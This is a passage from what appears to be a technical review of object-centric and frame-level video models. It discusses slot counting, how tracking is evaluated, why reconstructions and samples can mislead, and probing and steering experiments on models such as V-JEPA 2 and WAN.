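*Unsupervised and interpretable scene discovery with Discrete-Attend-Infer-Repeat* (Wang, Jamnik and Lio, 2018) made AIR's object categories readable by replacing its appearance code with a category variable and, for digits, one extra number for style. The resulting model, Discrete-AIR, kept AIR's variable number of objects. It counted correctly in 98.5% of images with up to three simple shapes, compared with 98.1% for AIR. On images with up to two digits, Discrete-AIR scored 98.4% and AIR scored 98.5%.

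The category variable makes it possible to count objects by kind, for example two squares and one triangle. The model gave the right category to 94.5% of the shapes and 87.1% of the digits, under the best possible matching of learned categories to true ones. This score compares the lists of categories for each image without using locations, so it would miss a square and a triangle whose categories were swapped. The model's reconstruction error was also 25% to 30% higher than AIR's, and the researchers gave it the same number of categories as the data contained.

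*Adaptive Slot Attention* (Fan, Bai and colleagues, 2024) introduced AdaSlot, a version of slot attention that starts with many slots and uses a small network to choose which ones to keep for each image, with a penalty on the expected number kept. Ouyang and colleagues object that keeping more slots lowers the reconstruction loss but raises the penalty. The number of slots kept therefore depends on how the researchers weight the two, much as AIR's count depends on its prior.

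The QASA model chooses slots by how concentrated their attention is. A slot wins a patch when it has the largest share of attention there, and its quality is the fraction of its total attention that falls on patches it wins. If a slot has shares of 0.9 and 0.8 in two patches that it wins, and 0.2 and 0.1 in two that it loses, its quality is 1.7/2.0, or 0.85. During training, QASA adds slots in order of quality, skipping those that mostly repeat others, until the chosen slots account for 80% of the patches. Only these slots contribute substantially to the reconstruction. After training, all slots compete for the patches, and those that win none drop out. But a slot concentrated on half a ball can also have high quality, so this measure alone cannot rule out splitting an object between slots.

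*MetaSlot* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) removes duplicate slots. It uses a codebook of 512 prototypes, which are typical slots learned from the whole dataset. After a first round of slot attention, the model matches each slot to its nearest prototype. If several slots match the same prototype, it keeps one and removes the rest, then runs slot attention again from the remaining prototypes.

MetaSlot keeps only one slot when several match the same prototype. This works well when two slots hold parts of one train, but it can fail when they hold two separate trains. The prototypes tend to represent kinds of object, such as keyboards, umbrellas or trucks. If two identical balls match the same prototype, only one slot remains for both, and the count is closer to the number of kinds than to the number of objects. On YouTube-VIS, adding MetaSlot to VideoSAUR raised FG-ARI from 49.0 to 67.3 and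 mBO from 30.8 to 33.7. These gains indicate better grouping, but the scores do not measure how often the number of slots was right or how well the model handled several objects of the same kind.

Removing slots causes a further problem in video. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a method that judges slots by the current frame cannot distinguish a hidden object from one that is not there. Their method, Temporal Slot Activation (TSA), keeps the slot but makes it inactive. Each slot has an activation $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1, which controls how much of the new state $\tilde s_t$ replaces the old one:

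$$s_t=\alpha_t\tilde s_t+(1-\alpha_t)s_{t-1}.$$

The same number scales the slot's weight in the decoder. When the red ball covers the blue ball, the blue ball's activation should drop towards 0, so its slot stops changing and no longer affects the reconstruction. When the blue ball reappears, its activation can rise again.

Two penalties train the activations without labels. The first is the average activation, and the second is the average of $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, which is largest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. Without them, about 80% of activations on YouTube-VIS were above 0.8, so counting active slots would usually have given the total number of slots. With the first penalty alone, many activations fell below 0.1, but the others spread across the middle of the range. With both penalties, most activations were close to 0 or 1, so the count depends less on the threshold.

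TSA's whole-video FG-ARI was 76.3 on YouTube-VIS, compared with 63.0 for the best earlier model in the comparison. On OVIS, a set of crowded real videos with heavy occlusion, it was 61.2 compared with 34.4. The penalty weight also affects FG-ARI. With seven slots and a weight of 0.10, keeping one slot fully active throughout a clip adds 0.10/7, or about 0.014, to the loss, so doing so lowers the total loss only if the slot reduces the rest of the loss by more than that. On YouTube-VIS, FG-ARI fell to 72.3 with a weight of 0.05 and to 68.4 with 0.25. Nguyen and colleagues used weights from 0.02 to 0.15, depending on the dataset.

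An inactive slot may hold a hidden ball or may be a spare. The number of active slots is therefore at best a count of visible regions, including the background. To count the blue ball while it is hidden, a person would also need to know which inactive slots held objects earlier and whether those objects have since left the scene.

STAITUS, which separates appearance from pose, also has a gate that adjusts the number of active slots. Wei and colleagues designed the gate to match the scene's complexity and reduce splitting. But a more complex scene may not contain more objects. One ball on a patterned carpet may take more information to describe than three balls on a plain floor.

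### What counts as one object

Even a score based on matching needs a list of true objects, and someone has to decide what belongs on it. A person, the person's arm and the crowd around them could each be one object. Kipf and colleagues call the notion of an object "ambiguous and task-dependent", and found that a hint in the first frame can change the level at which SAVi divides a scene into objects.

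Their example is a pair of green fists, which the dataset labels as a single object. When they gave SAVi one box around both fists, one slot followed the pair, and when they gave it a box for each fist, two slots followed them separately. They describe this as anecdotal evidence, but it shows that the same trained model can represent the fists in the same video as either one object or two. The user determined SAVi's count in this test by choosing how many boxes to draw.

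Unlabelled video gives some evidence about what belongs together, because things that move together take less information to describe as a unit than separately. But an arm moves partly with the body and partly by itself, and a distant crowd may drift across the frame as one mass. Whether one slot or several best describe such cases depends on how much a slot can store, how much noise the model assumes and how many slots it has. More video of the same kind would not show whether the user wants to count people or crowds.

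Benchmarks sometimes score the same masks by two standards. Ouyang and colleagues report mBO both for individual objects and for all objects of a class combined. If an image contains two dogs of equal size and one mask covers both exactly, the score is 0.5 for individual objects and 1 for classes. If each dog has its own perfect mask, the scores are 1 and 0.5. Someone who needs the number of dogs could train a readout with labels to group the slots into dogs, but the count would then be decodable rather than explicit.

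## What can reconstructions and samples show?

Papers on object-centric video models usually support their scores with pictures. Kosiorek and colleagues show SQAIR's results in rows, with the input frames above the reconstructions and a coloured box around each glimpse. Papers on models that use masks often include another row that shows each slot's region in its own colour. If the boxes surround the digits and the reconstructed digits look right, it is natural to conclude that the model has found the objects and is following them.

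A good reconstruction shows that the latent variables and the decoder together contain enough information to redraw those frames. A box shows where a position variable placed a glimpse, and a coloured region shows which pixels a slot accounts for. Viewers may infer more than the pictures establish, such as that a region is a person, that the boxes around a 3 in frames 1 and 8 belong to the same slot, or that results on other videos would look just as good.

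Viewers can easily see more structure in masks than there is. Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026), in *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies*, trained two slot models to divide photographs into objects and the objects into parts. The masks in their examples look plausible, but the models found only 2.21% and 1.74% of the labelled parts. A part counted as found if its intersection over union with a mask reached 0.5. The researchers point out that the reconstruction loss alone does not specify which division of a scene is intended.

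### Correct pixels from the wrong slots

Suppose SQAIR reconstructs three frames with a red ball and a blue ball. The table shows which slot could hold each ball if the model tracks them, swaps them or discovers them again in every frame.

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | red 1, blue 2 | red 1, blue 2 | red 1, blue 2 |
| Identity swap | red 1, blue 2 | red 2, blue 1 | red 2, blue 1 |
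| Rediscovery | red 1, blue 2 | red 3, blue 4 | red 5, blue 6 |

SQAIR adds its glimpses together, so their order makes no difference and all three reconstructions can be identical. The boxes are in the same places too, so a change in order is visible only in their colours, which show the slot index.

Both failures occurred in Kosiorek and colleagues' experiments. In some training runs, SQAIR used only its discovery phase, finding every digit again in each frame instead of tracking it. In others, it rediscovered the digits in the second frame and began tracking them in the third. It also sometimes rediscovered a digit that had heavily overlapped another.

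The identity swaps came from an earlier variant whose propagation phase, like discovery, had access to the whole frame. With this access, propagation often ignored the variables from the previous frame and went through the digits in a new order. Giving it a low-resolution image or a compressed encoding of the frame did not prevent the swaps. They stopped only when propagation had to work from a glimpse at each object's predicted location.

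SQAIR's full training objective favours tracking, because tracking makes the divergence term smaller. But some runs still settled on rediscovery, and the divergence term is not visible in the images.

Other errors are visible in the pixels. In one example, SQAIR rediscovered a 5 and a 2 in the second frame but redrew them as a 6 and a 7, which it kept drawing for the rest of the video. Without the input frames for comparison, this reconstruction would look correct, because both digits are sharp and move smoothly.

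### Lower error, worse tracking

A reconstruction error summarises thousands of frames, so it avoids the problem of hand-picked examples, but it still measures only pixels. Weis and colleagues benchmarked video models and reported each model's tracking accuracy and its squared error, summed over the pixels and colour channels of a frame. The table compares these two measures on the 3D-room videos and the textured videos.

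| Model | Error, 3D room | MOTA, 3D room | Error, textured | MOTA, textured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OP3 | 3.0 | 65.4 | 132.8 | −110.4 |
| SCALOR | 6.4 | 74.6 | 133.7 | −99.2 |
| ViMON | 6.4 | 89.0 | 171.4 | −85.5 |
| MONet | 12.2 | 37.0 | 200.5 | −73.3 |

In the 3D room, OP3 has less than half of ViMON's reconstruction error but tracks objects much worse. It produced 25.3 false positives per 100 true objects, compared with 4.2 for ViMON, because it split objects between slots and assigned slots to small pieces of the background. Splitting an object need not raise the reconstruction error, since the combined slots can still reproduce the whole object.

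On the textured videos, ranking the models by reconstruction error gives exactly the reverse of ranking them by MOTA. All four models tracked badly, and much of the difference in their MOTA comes from how many spurious masks they produced, so the reversal does not mean that worse reconstruction improves tracking. For example, MONet has a better MOTA than ViMON, although it matched only 24.7% of the objects and ViMON matched 34.7%.

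Low error and good tracking can also go together. OP3 had the lowest error and the highest MOTA on the plain sprites of VMDS, and SCALOR had both on Sprites-MOT. Error may be more useful for comparing runs of the same model. Across Tracking-by-Animation's three runs on VMDS, MOTA fell from 68.5 to 56.0 to 38.9 as error rose from 26.0 to 27.5 to 30.8. Three runs are too few to establish a rule, but a run that fails to draw the sprites is unlikely to be tracking them.

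Choosing a model's size by how well it reconstructs video can favor a model that misses most objects. When Weis and colleagues tuned SCALOR for the textured videos, the version with the best validation loss had 128 latent variables for the background and 128 for each object's appearance. It redrew the whole frame from the background variables and matched only about 3% of the objects. Cutting the weight of the reconstruction term tenfold did not help. The researchers instead chose the version with the best MOTA on validation videos, which required labels.

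SQAIR's comparison with AIR shows that models with similar reconstruction error can differ greatly in the structure they infer. AIR's reconstruction score on moving digits was 44.1 higher than that of the fully connected SQAIR, although AIR miscounted the digits far more often. With pixel noise of 0.3, this corresponds to a difference in squared error of $44.1\times2\times0.3^2$, or about 7.9 over ten frames, which is less than one completely wrong pixel per frame.

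### Why the loss allows it

A pixel loss barely penalizes leaving out an object that resembles the background, just as AIR gains little by drawing a faint one. If a sprite of 100 pixels differs from the background by 0.05 in each of three colour channels, leaving it out adds only 0.75 to the squared error, while ViMON's average error for a whole VMDS frame was 10.7. Weis and colleagues attribute the trouble all four video models had with such objects to this small penalty. People also find it hard to notice when such an object is missing from the reconstruction.

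A second reason is that a strong decoder can redraw several objects from one slot. *Illiterate DALL-E Learns to Compose* (Singh, Deng and Ahn, 2021) explains this with a white ball of brightness 1.0 and a grey ball of brightness 0.5. Many slot models use a spatial broadcast decoder, a small network that computes a pixel's colour from a slot and the pixel's coordinates. Early in training, its output is almost constant across the image or changes smoothly. This is enough if each ball has its own slot, because one slot needs the value 1.0 everywhere, the other needs 0.5, and the masks determine where each value appears. If both balls share a slot, the colour has to change abruptly between them, at a place that depends on the balls' positions. Separate slots are therefore easier to learn.

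A more powerful decoder removes this advantage. When Singh, Deng and Ahn replaced the broadcast decoder with a strong convolutional one, slots captured several objects, and sometimes one slot captured the entire scene. They showed this in example images without measuring how often it happened.

Engelcke, Parker Jones and Posner (2020), in *Reconstruction Bottlenecks in Object-Centric Generative Models*, tested the effect systematically in GENESIS, a still-image model with separate sets of networks for the components' masks and appearance. They trained 90 models on three datasets, using either a broadcast decoder or a stronger one for appearance, and varied the number of latent variables available to it.

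With the broadcast decoder, GENESIS divided the scenes into components with anywhere from 1 to 256 latent variables, though somewhat less well with the fewest. With the stronger decoder, it did so only when there were few latent variables. With more, it consistently put everything into one component, though its reconstructions could still be good. Too few variables harmed both the reconstruction and the division into objects.

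To find out why, Engelcke and colleagues trained the appearance networks on whole images without masks. On images of coloured sprites, the stronger network, with 32 latent variables, reached a fixed reconstruction target after 79,000 steps. The broadcast network had not reached it after 500,000 steps, even with 256 variables. If one component can already reconstruct a whole scene, dividing the scene among several components brings little benefit.

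Engelcke and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the same principle applies to models with spatial transformers, such as AIR and SQAIR, where the glimpse size would be the limit. SQAIR's digit glimpses are 20 by 20 pixels and its frames are 50 by 50. If one glimpse covered the whole frame, each of its pixels would have to represent more than six pixels of the frame, and the digits would be blurred. A limit set by glimpse size would explain why AIR can merge two overlapping digits and still draw them well, since both fit into one glimpse.

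Weak decoders also cause errors. A broadcast decoder favours smooth colours, so it tends to merge objects of similar colour and split objects with several colours. In photographs of faces, slot attention with this decoder usually put hair and background into one slot when their colours matched, but could separate them when the colours differed.

Not every strong decoder puts the whole scene into one slot. Singh, Deng and Ahn introduced SLATE, which turns an image into a grid of discrete codes and uses a transformer to reconstruct them from the slots. Its pictures were sharper than those of the broadcast decoder, and it separated the hair from the background in the same photographs. Letting each slot attend to the image in four ways at once reduced SLATE's squared error on cartoon faces from 391 to 136, but they warn that on simpler images this can make a slot more likely to collect several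 objects, and they used the ordinary version there.

A sharper reconstruction may come from better slots or from a decoder that depends less on how the slots divide the scene. A person has to look at the slots separately to tell which.

### Plausible samples

A reconstruction starts from a real frame, while a sample starts from the prior. Even so, a convincing sample does not necessarily show that the model has learned how objects look and move. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) explain why in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*. A program that stores the training images and returns one at random produces perfect samples, but it assigns very low probability to new images and has no variable for any object's position.

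Researchers often check for copying by showing each sample beside the most similar training image. This catches only the simplest cases. Theis and colleagues shifted small photographs by a few pixels and looked for the nearest training image by squared distance. For some images, a two-pixel shift changed which training image was nearest, although the picture looked almost the same. A video model that stored training clips and moved them slightly could therefore pass the test.

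Samples are also a poor way to find out what a model leaves out. Suppose two balls collide in 1% of real videos and the model never generates a collision. A figure with 20 samples from a perfect model would still contain no collisions 82% of the time, so a figure without collisions is only weak evidence that the model omits them.

High likelihood does not guarantee good samples either. Let $p$ be a good model and $q$ a model that generates noise, and suppose we use $p$ for 1% of samples and $q$ for the rest. The log-likelihood of the mixture satisfies

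$$\log\left[0.01\,p(x)+0.99\,q(x)\right]\ \ge\ \log p(x)-\log 100\ \approx\ \log p(x)-4.61.$$

On moving digits, the convolutional SQAIR's log-likelihood was 223 higher than that of the convolutional VRNN. Replacing 99% of SQAIR's samples with noise would reduce this lead by at most 4.61.

The mixture could also still interpret real videos well. For a given video $x$, the probability that it came from the good model is

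$$\alpha=\sigma\left(\log p(x)-\log q(x)-\log 99\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If $p$ assigns the video a log-probability 200 higher than $q$ does, $\alpha$ is almost exactly 1. Theis and colleagues use this to show that a model with terrible samples can be good at classifying images or filling in missing pixels. The same calculation applies to inferring the position of a ball, so bad samples do not prove that a model's variables are bad.

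Samples also cannot show whether the latent variables represent what they are named after, because a model with a rotated code, which mixes the two balls, can generate exactly the same samples. A decoder that ignores some of its latent variables can also generate plausible videos.

An experiment with SLATE suggests that a change can improve a model's samples while making it worse at discovering objects. On images of simple 3D shapes, replacing the discrete codes at the input with ordinary image features improved the samples, lowering their Fréchet distance to real images from 36.75 to 32.07. But Singh, Deng and Ahn took the attention maps as a sign that the discrete codes help the model separate objects.

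Samples that continue a real video are more informative, because there may be a real continuation to compare them with. Kosiorek and colleagues gave SQAIR three frames of moving digits and let it generate the rest. The digits kept their appearance and followed paths similar to the real ones, which the researchers took as a hint that SQAIR had learned the motion well. Measuring the distance between the generated and real positions would test this. The pedestrian clips were only five frames long, so there were no real frames to compare with their continuations.

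### Failures that people found by looking

Pictures are better at revealing failures than at ruling them out. One video where the boxes trade colours proves that a model can swap identities, but a video without a swap is only weak evidence that the model won't swap them in other videos.

The coloured boxes made SQAIR's rediscovery failure obvious, though per-frame counting accuracy can miss it. Similarly, the convolutional VRNN had a respectable reconstruction score, but its reconstructed digits changed from frame to frame, and the first frame often looked different from the rest. Its samples had the same problem and did not resemble real digits. Despite their warnings, Theis and colleagues also consider samples useful for seeing why a model fails and how to improve it.

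Weis and colleagues decided what to measure by inspecting failures on VMDS, such as the large sprites that Tracking-by-Animation had pieced together from small ones. They then designed test sets for occlusion, colour and size. Tracking-by-Animation's MOTA was 54.5% on the ordinary videos, 74.3% on small sprites and 25.6% on large ones. The other three models' scores fell by only 8 to 16 points on large sprites, which the researchers attribute to large objects covering each other more often.

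### A stronger way to inspect a model

The following protocol would make pictures better evidence about a model's variables. Most of its steps need no labels.

1. Choose the videos at random before looking at any results, and show all of them. Weis and colleagues did this in an appendix, with examples from every model on every dataset it could handle. If a paper also includes hand-picked examples, it should present them separately.

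2. Show the slot index in every frame, as a number or a fixed colour, and never reuse a colour for a new slot. Otherwise, a viewer cannot distinguish tracking from rediscovery. For models with explicit variables, print the position and presence values beside the picture.

3. Draw each slot alone, including the background and any slots that seem empty. This would have exposed the version of SCALOR that drew everything from its background variables. It also shows when one glimpse contains two digits, or when two slots each hold half of a cube.

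4. Use long videos in which objects cross, disappear and return, and include some objects that look alike. Ten frames of well-separated digits give a model few opportunities to swap them. The video should continue for long enough after each crossing to show which slot holds which object.

5. Edit one variable at a time and write down the expected result first, including how far the ball should move and what should stay the same. An edit chosen after trying many others, because it looked good, is much weaker evidence.

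6. Count the failures and report them as a share of all the videos, objects and training runs examined. SQAIR's tracking failures varied between training runs, so videos from a single run could make them look either universal or nonexistent. If 20 random videos contain no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, and it takes about 300 videos to bring that limit down to 1%. The denominator also has to include the cases a model never got far enough to attempt. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues found that their two models linked parts to the right object 96% and 98% of the time, but they could calculate this for only 0.73% and 0.60% of the labelled parts, because the models had missed nearly all the others or the objects they belonged to.

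## How opaque are frame representations?

A frame-level code has no part reserved for the blue ball, so a person cannot look up the ball's position in it, though the position may still be easy to extract. Kosiorek and colleagues described the VRNN's latent variables as hard to interpret, yet a classifier trained on them predicted the sum of the digits correctly in 85% of frames. Since then, researchers have probed much larger frame-level models, and a few have tried to change what these models represent.

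### Which object changed?

Saanum, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2024), in *Next State Prediction Gives Rise to Entangled, Yet Compositional Representations of Objects*, tested whether a model without slots can learn to keep objects apart. Their main model has an encoder that turns each frame into a single vector, $z_t$, and a second network, $d$, that predicts the next vector. Training minimises

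$$\lVert z_{t+1}-d(z_t,a_t)\rVert^2+\max\left(0,\ \lambda-\lVert z^{-}-d(z_t,a_t)\rVert^2\right),$$

where $a_t$ is an action, if the dataset has actions, and $z^-$ is the code of some other frame. The first term pulls the prediction towards the code of the real next frame. The second pushes it at least a set distance away from the codes of other frames, since otherwise the encoder could give every frame the same code. Nothing in this loss refers to objects.

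The researchers used five datasets. Two are simple, one with cubes that actions push around a grid and one with three bodies that follow physical laws. The third has four sprites that change position, size and angle at random, the fourth has five colliding cubes in a 3D simulation, and the fifth has 3D scenes in which the number and kind of objects vary. After training, the researchers made pairs of frames that differed in only one object and computed the absolute change in each number in the code. They then used a linear classifier to identify which object had changed.

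With the most training data, its accuracy was close to 100% on the two simple datasets and about 70% on the harder ones. Guessing among four sprites would be right 25% of the time, and untrained networks did only slightly better.

Training models to predict the next frame made most of the difference. Another contrastive model learned to match each frame with an altered copy of itself instead, and its accuracy stayed near chance. Autoencoders showed a similar pattern. For those trained to predict the next frame, objects became steadily easier to separate as the training set grew in four of the five datasets. For those that only reconstructed the current frame, this happened in one dataset. These autoencoders produced better reconstructions, but their objects were much harder to separate in the 3D scenes.

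Saanum and colleagues also compared their main model with a counterpart that divides its code into slots. Each model predicted several steps ahead, and they checked whether the correct final frame, out of 1,000 candidates, was the closest match to the predicted code. The model without slots did about as well or better on every dataset, so it did not need slots to predict how the objects would move.

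### How codes can overlap and still be separable

The objects never got entirely separate variables in these models. Many variables responded to more than one object, and the classifier could still tell the objects apart. To see how, suppose a code stores the horizontal positions of the red ball, $a$, and the blue ball, $b$, as

$$z_1=0.2a+b,\qquad z_2=a+0.2b.$$

If the red ball moves by 0.5, the two variables change by 0.1 and 0.5. If the blue ball moves by 0.5, they change by 0.5 and 0.1. Although both variables depend on both balls, a linear classifier only has to compare the two changes to identify which ball moved.

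Changing this code is harder than reading it. Raising $z_2$ alone by 1 moves the red ball 1.04 to the right and the blue ball 0.21 to the left. To move only the red ball by 1, we have to raise $z_1$ by 0.2 and $z_2$ by 1, and we would need labelled examples to find that combination.

The classifier can also fail when the code contains the objects' positions. In the rotated code, $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt2$, moving either ball by 0.5 changes both variables by 0.35, ignoring sign. The classifier then cannot tell which ball moved, although a linear probe could recover both positions exactly. The near-chance score of the model trained without prediction therefore does not prove that its code lacks the objects' positions.

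Overlap may even be useful. Saanum and colleagues compared the changes in the code across 300 pairs of frames. In the slotted model, two changes were similar mainly when they involved the same object. In the model without slots, two changes of the same kind, such as shrinking a heart and shrinking a square, were almost as similar as two changes to the same object. They suggest that this helps a model apply what it has learned about one object to another. A person inspecting the code may therefore find it easier to tell that something shrank than to tell that it was the heart.

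### Motion and position in large video models

Large video encoders usually keep a vector for every patch of the video instead of one vector per frame. Each vector is tied to a place, not an object, and attention can add information to it from all the other patches.

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained probes on every layer of two such encoders, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. V-JEPA 2 learns by predicting the features of hidden patches, and VideoMAE-v2 by reconstructing their pixels. One task used IntPhys, a benchmark of matched videos that show either a possible event or an impossible one, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. In V-JEPA 2, probe accuracy jumped from about 50% to between 85% and 95% roughly a third of the way through the network. It peaked in the middle layers and fell towards the output, so probing only the last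 layer would underestimate what the model represents.

The motion experiment used 392 rendered videos of a single rolling ball, with eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting points. Probes could recover speed from the earliest layers, but direction only from about a third of the way through the model. From that depth on, probes could decode direction from many individual patches, and a probe trained on one half of the frame also worked on the other half. Patches other than the one covering the ball therefore also store its direction.

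CLEVRER is a harder test than the single-ball videos because it shows several moving objects of different colours, shapes and materials, so it matters which object's direction a patch represents. When Joseph and colleagues trained a separate probe for each object's velocity, the probes improved at the same depth as before, but their $R^2$ stayed below 0.4, compared with 0.97 for direction in the single-ball videos. The difference may come partly from the videos themselves, but it suggests that results for one ball may not extend to two.

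Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, probed video diffusion models, which generate a video by starting from noise and removing it step by step. To get the model's internal states for a real video, they ran this process backwards. An autoencoder first compresses the video into a code, $Z_1$. The model's learned velocity field, $v$, describes how a noisy code moves towards a clean one, so each backward step subtracts it:

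$$Z_{t_k}=Z_{t_{k+1}}-(t_{k+1}-t_k)\,v(Z_{t_{k+1}},t_{k+1}).$$

They trained linear probes on every block of the network to tell possible videos from impossible ones. Averaged over all blocks and over IntPhys and a similar benchmark, accuracy was 81.27% for the diffusion model WAN and 71.36% for the smallest V-JEPA 2. Averaging over blocks lowers V-JEPA 2's score because its early layers contain little of this signal. In WAN's best block, accuracy reached 88.9%, which is within the range Joseph and colleagues found in V-JEPA 2's better layers on IntPhys.

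The same probes did no better than chance on the autoencoder's compressed code. But this code is the diffusion network's only source of information about the video, so it must already have contained the information in a form that a linear probe could not use, and the network made it accessible. A linear probe's failure therefore doesn't show that the information is absent.

Other probes recovered the starting position and velocity of a ball thrown through the air. Across the three diffusion models that Esmati and colleagues tested, the $R^2$ was at least 0.99 for position and between 0.88 and 0.99 for velocity. These videos, too, contained only one ball.

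When the researchers ran WAN backwards in 20 steps instead of 100, they could still regenerate the video from the recovered noise with only a mild loss of quality, but the plausibility probe's accuracy fell from 82% to 57%. A good reconstruction therefore did not guarantee that a probe could still decode plausibility from the intermediate states.

### Changing a code that has no named variables

Decoding a property does not show that the model uses it, so several of these studies also intervened. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* describes an attempt to change how a smaller encoder, VideoMAE-base, represents physical plausibility. A linear probe on layer 5 separated possible from impossible videos with 70.1% accuracy. The probe's weights, $w$, define a direction in the representation, and the intervention adds $\alpha w/\lVert w\rVert$ to every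 patch's vector. With $\alpha=5$, the probe's average probability that a video was impossible rose from 0.595 to 1.0, and with $\alpha=-5$ it fell to about 0.

This looks like complete control, but the same probe that supplied the direction also judged the result. Its output before conversion to a probability is $w\cdot h+c$, where $h$ is the average of the patches and $c$ is a constant. The intervention changes this to

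$$w\cdot\left(h+\alpha\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}\right)+c=w\cdot h+c+\alpha\lVert w\rVert.$$

A large enough $\alpha$ will therefore produce either answer, even for a probe trained on random labels. The probe measures layer 5, so adding the vector in layers 6 to 11 could not have changed its judgments. The paper reports that it changed none, and wrongly treats this as evidence that the effect is localised. A convincing test would measure an output that the probe doesn't produce, such as a video decoded from the altered state.

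Steering was harder for direction of motion. Joseph and colleagues trained a probe for direction, removed the part of the code it used, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until the probes failed. This took about 40 to 50 rounds in the layers where direction first becomes decodable. Changing the code along one probe's axis left the decoded direction more than 80° from the target, while changing it along all the probes' axes brought the error below 0.5°. Success was again measured by the decoded direction, so the result mainly shows how widely direction is spread across the code.

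They got closer to a causal explanation by blocking attention to nearby patches and frames in the layers where direction first becomes decodable. The $R^2$ for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14, and accuracy on possible and impossible videos fell from 78.3% to 61.7%. Accuracy at classifying still images barely changed, from 33.7% to 33.1%. Local comparisons between frames therefore seem necessary for encoding direction, though the experiment does not isolate a variable that a person could adjust.

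Esmati and colleagues found that a property may be easiest to decode in one part of a model but easiest to change in another. They added noise to one block of WAN at a time, generated videos, and used their probes to judge how plausible the videos were. Noise in blocks 3 to 5 had the largest effect, but plausibility was most decodable at block 22.

### What V-JEPA 2 keeps of a hidden ball

*Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) examines whether V-JEPA 2 continues to represent an object after it disappears from view. The model's encoder turns the visible patches into features, and its predictor uses those features to fill in the features of hidden patches. The paper tests the released model in three sizes, without further training.

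The researchers rendered two versions of each video. In both, a ball rolls along a straight line, but at a certain moment it vanishes in one version and carries on in the other. From then on, they hid the strip along the ball's path from the model. The two versions are identical outside the strip, so the predictor has to fill it in from the same input in both cases. The encoder then processed each complete video, which gave features for the strip with the ball, $z_{\text{present}}$, and without it, $z_{\text{absent}}$. The test counts the ball as present if the predictor's output, $\hat z$, is closer to $z_{\text{present}}$. Each result is the share of 60 scenes in which the ball is counted as present. The scenes vary in the size of the ball and the number of other moving shapes.

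A yes-or-no decision can miss a weak trace of the ball, so they also measured how far the output lies along the line between the two versions:

$$\alpha=\frac{(\hat z-z_{\text{absent}})\cdot(z_{\text{present}}-z_{\text{absent}})}{\lVert z_{\text{present}}-z_{\text{absent}}\rVert^2}.$$

Here 0 matches the version without the ball and 1 matches the version with it.

Several controls help rule out false conclusions. In one, the videos never contain a ball, which shows how often the test falsely detects one. In another, a ball leaves the frame as the strip disappears, so a model that encodes only that there was a ball somewhere should not pass. A third replaces the predictor's output with a copy of the last visible features, which gives the score for freezing the last view.

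With the rest of the frame visible, the middle-sized model represented a moving ball as present in 92% of scenes in the first step it was hidden, and in none 0.27 seconds later. The smaller and larger models stopped representing it about as quickly. The models represented a stationary ball as present more often. From about half a second on, the middle-sized model did so in 41% of scenes on average, and the other two in 16% and 13%. Copying the last view would have scored 97% or 98%.

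A linear probe on the encoder's features detected a visible ball in every case, even one with a radius of 4 pixels, so the encoder was not the problem. When a box closed over the ball and carried it away, a probe on the box's features still predicted whether there was a ball inside with 91% to 100% accuracy for the next 3.5 seconds.

The researchers then opened the box but hid its contents from the model, so the predictor had to fill them in. The table shows the middle-sized model's results in per cent, by how long the box had been closed.

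| Test of a ball in a moving box | 0.53 s | 1.07 s | 2.00 s | 2.93 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output is closer to the version with the ball | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The encoder's probe finds the ball in the output | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A copy of the closed box's features is closer to the version with the ball | 37 | 35 | 30 | 28 |
| Accuracy of a new probe trained on the output | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |

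In the last row, a new probe had to distinguish the predictor's outputs for boxes that had contained a ball from its outputs for boxes that never had. It was almost always right, so the ball left some trace in the predictor's output, but the trace differed from how the encoder represents a visible ball. A researcher with labels could therefore train a probe and report that the ball was decodable almost 100% of the time, even though a planner that had learned to recognize a ball from the encoder's features would treat the box as empty.

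The moving ball also left a measurable trace. After 0.53 seconds, $\alpha$ was 0.43, compared with 0.14 when there had never been a ball and 0.87 for a copy of the last view. Xie and Alanwar therefore say that the model keeps the information but loses the decision.

The encoder's high scores also need not mean that it remembers anything. It processes the whole clip at once, and attention connects every patch to every other in both directions, so the features of the closed box can draw on the earlier frames in which the ball went in. If the next clip started after the box had closed, those frames would be missing. To remember the ball, a model has to store information about it in a state that remains available without the earlier frames, and use that state when it predicts.

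Xie and Alanwar hypothesize, but have not established, that the predictor fills in hidden patches mainly from their visible neighbours in the same frame. When they showed the ball again at the end of the clip, only the hidden step just before its return changed, and only from 0% to 15%. When they also hid 90% of the surroundings, as in V-JEPA 2's training, the middle-sized model kept a moving ball for 1.1 seconds, but the other two models did not.

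The weakness isn't inherent to this kind of model. After the predictor was trained for 3,000 more steps on synthetic videos of balls in boxes, the test found the ball in 100% of scenes at every delay. This is not surprising, since those videos came from the same renderer as the test, but the score was still 85% to 97% with natural backgrounds. The training also raised the middle-sized model's accuracy on IntPhys from 84.2% to 93.3%. Similar training without hidden box contents raised it to 94.3%, although those models still lost the ball in the box in most scenes. A good score for telling possible from impossible videos is therefore weak evidence that a model keeps track of hidden objects.

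The exit control was useful for testing a different model, Cosmos, which predicts a video as a sequence of discrete codes. After a box had carried a ball for about a second, Cosmos gave the ball's reappearance a much higher probability than it did for a box that had never held one, which could suggest memory. The advantage disappeared when the comparison was a video in which the ball had left the frame as the box closed, so Cosmos apparently encoded that there had been a ball but not that it was in the moving box. Cosmos passed this control when the box stayed still.

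All the hidden-ball curves come from one renderer, and Xie and Alanwar did not test any slot model. Their results therefore cannot show that slots would have kept representing the hidden ball. iSEE puts a slot on hold when its object disappears, so it would be a natural candidate for the same test.

### Slots against the features they summarise

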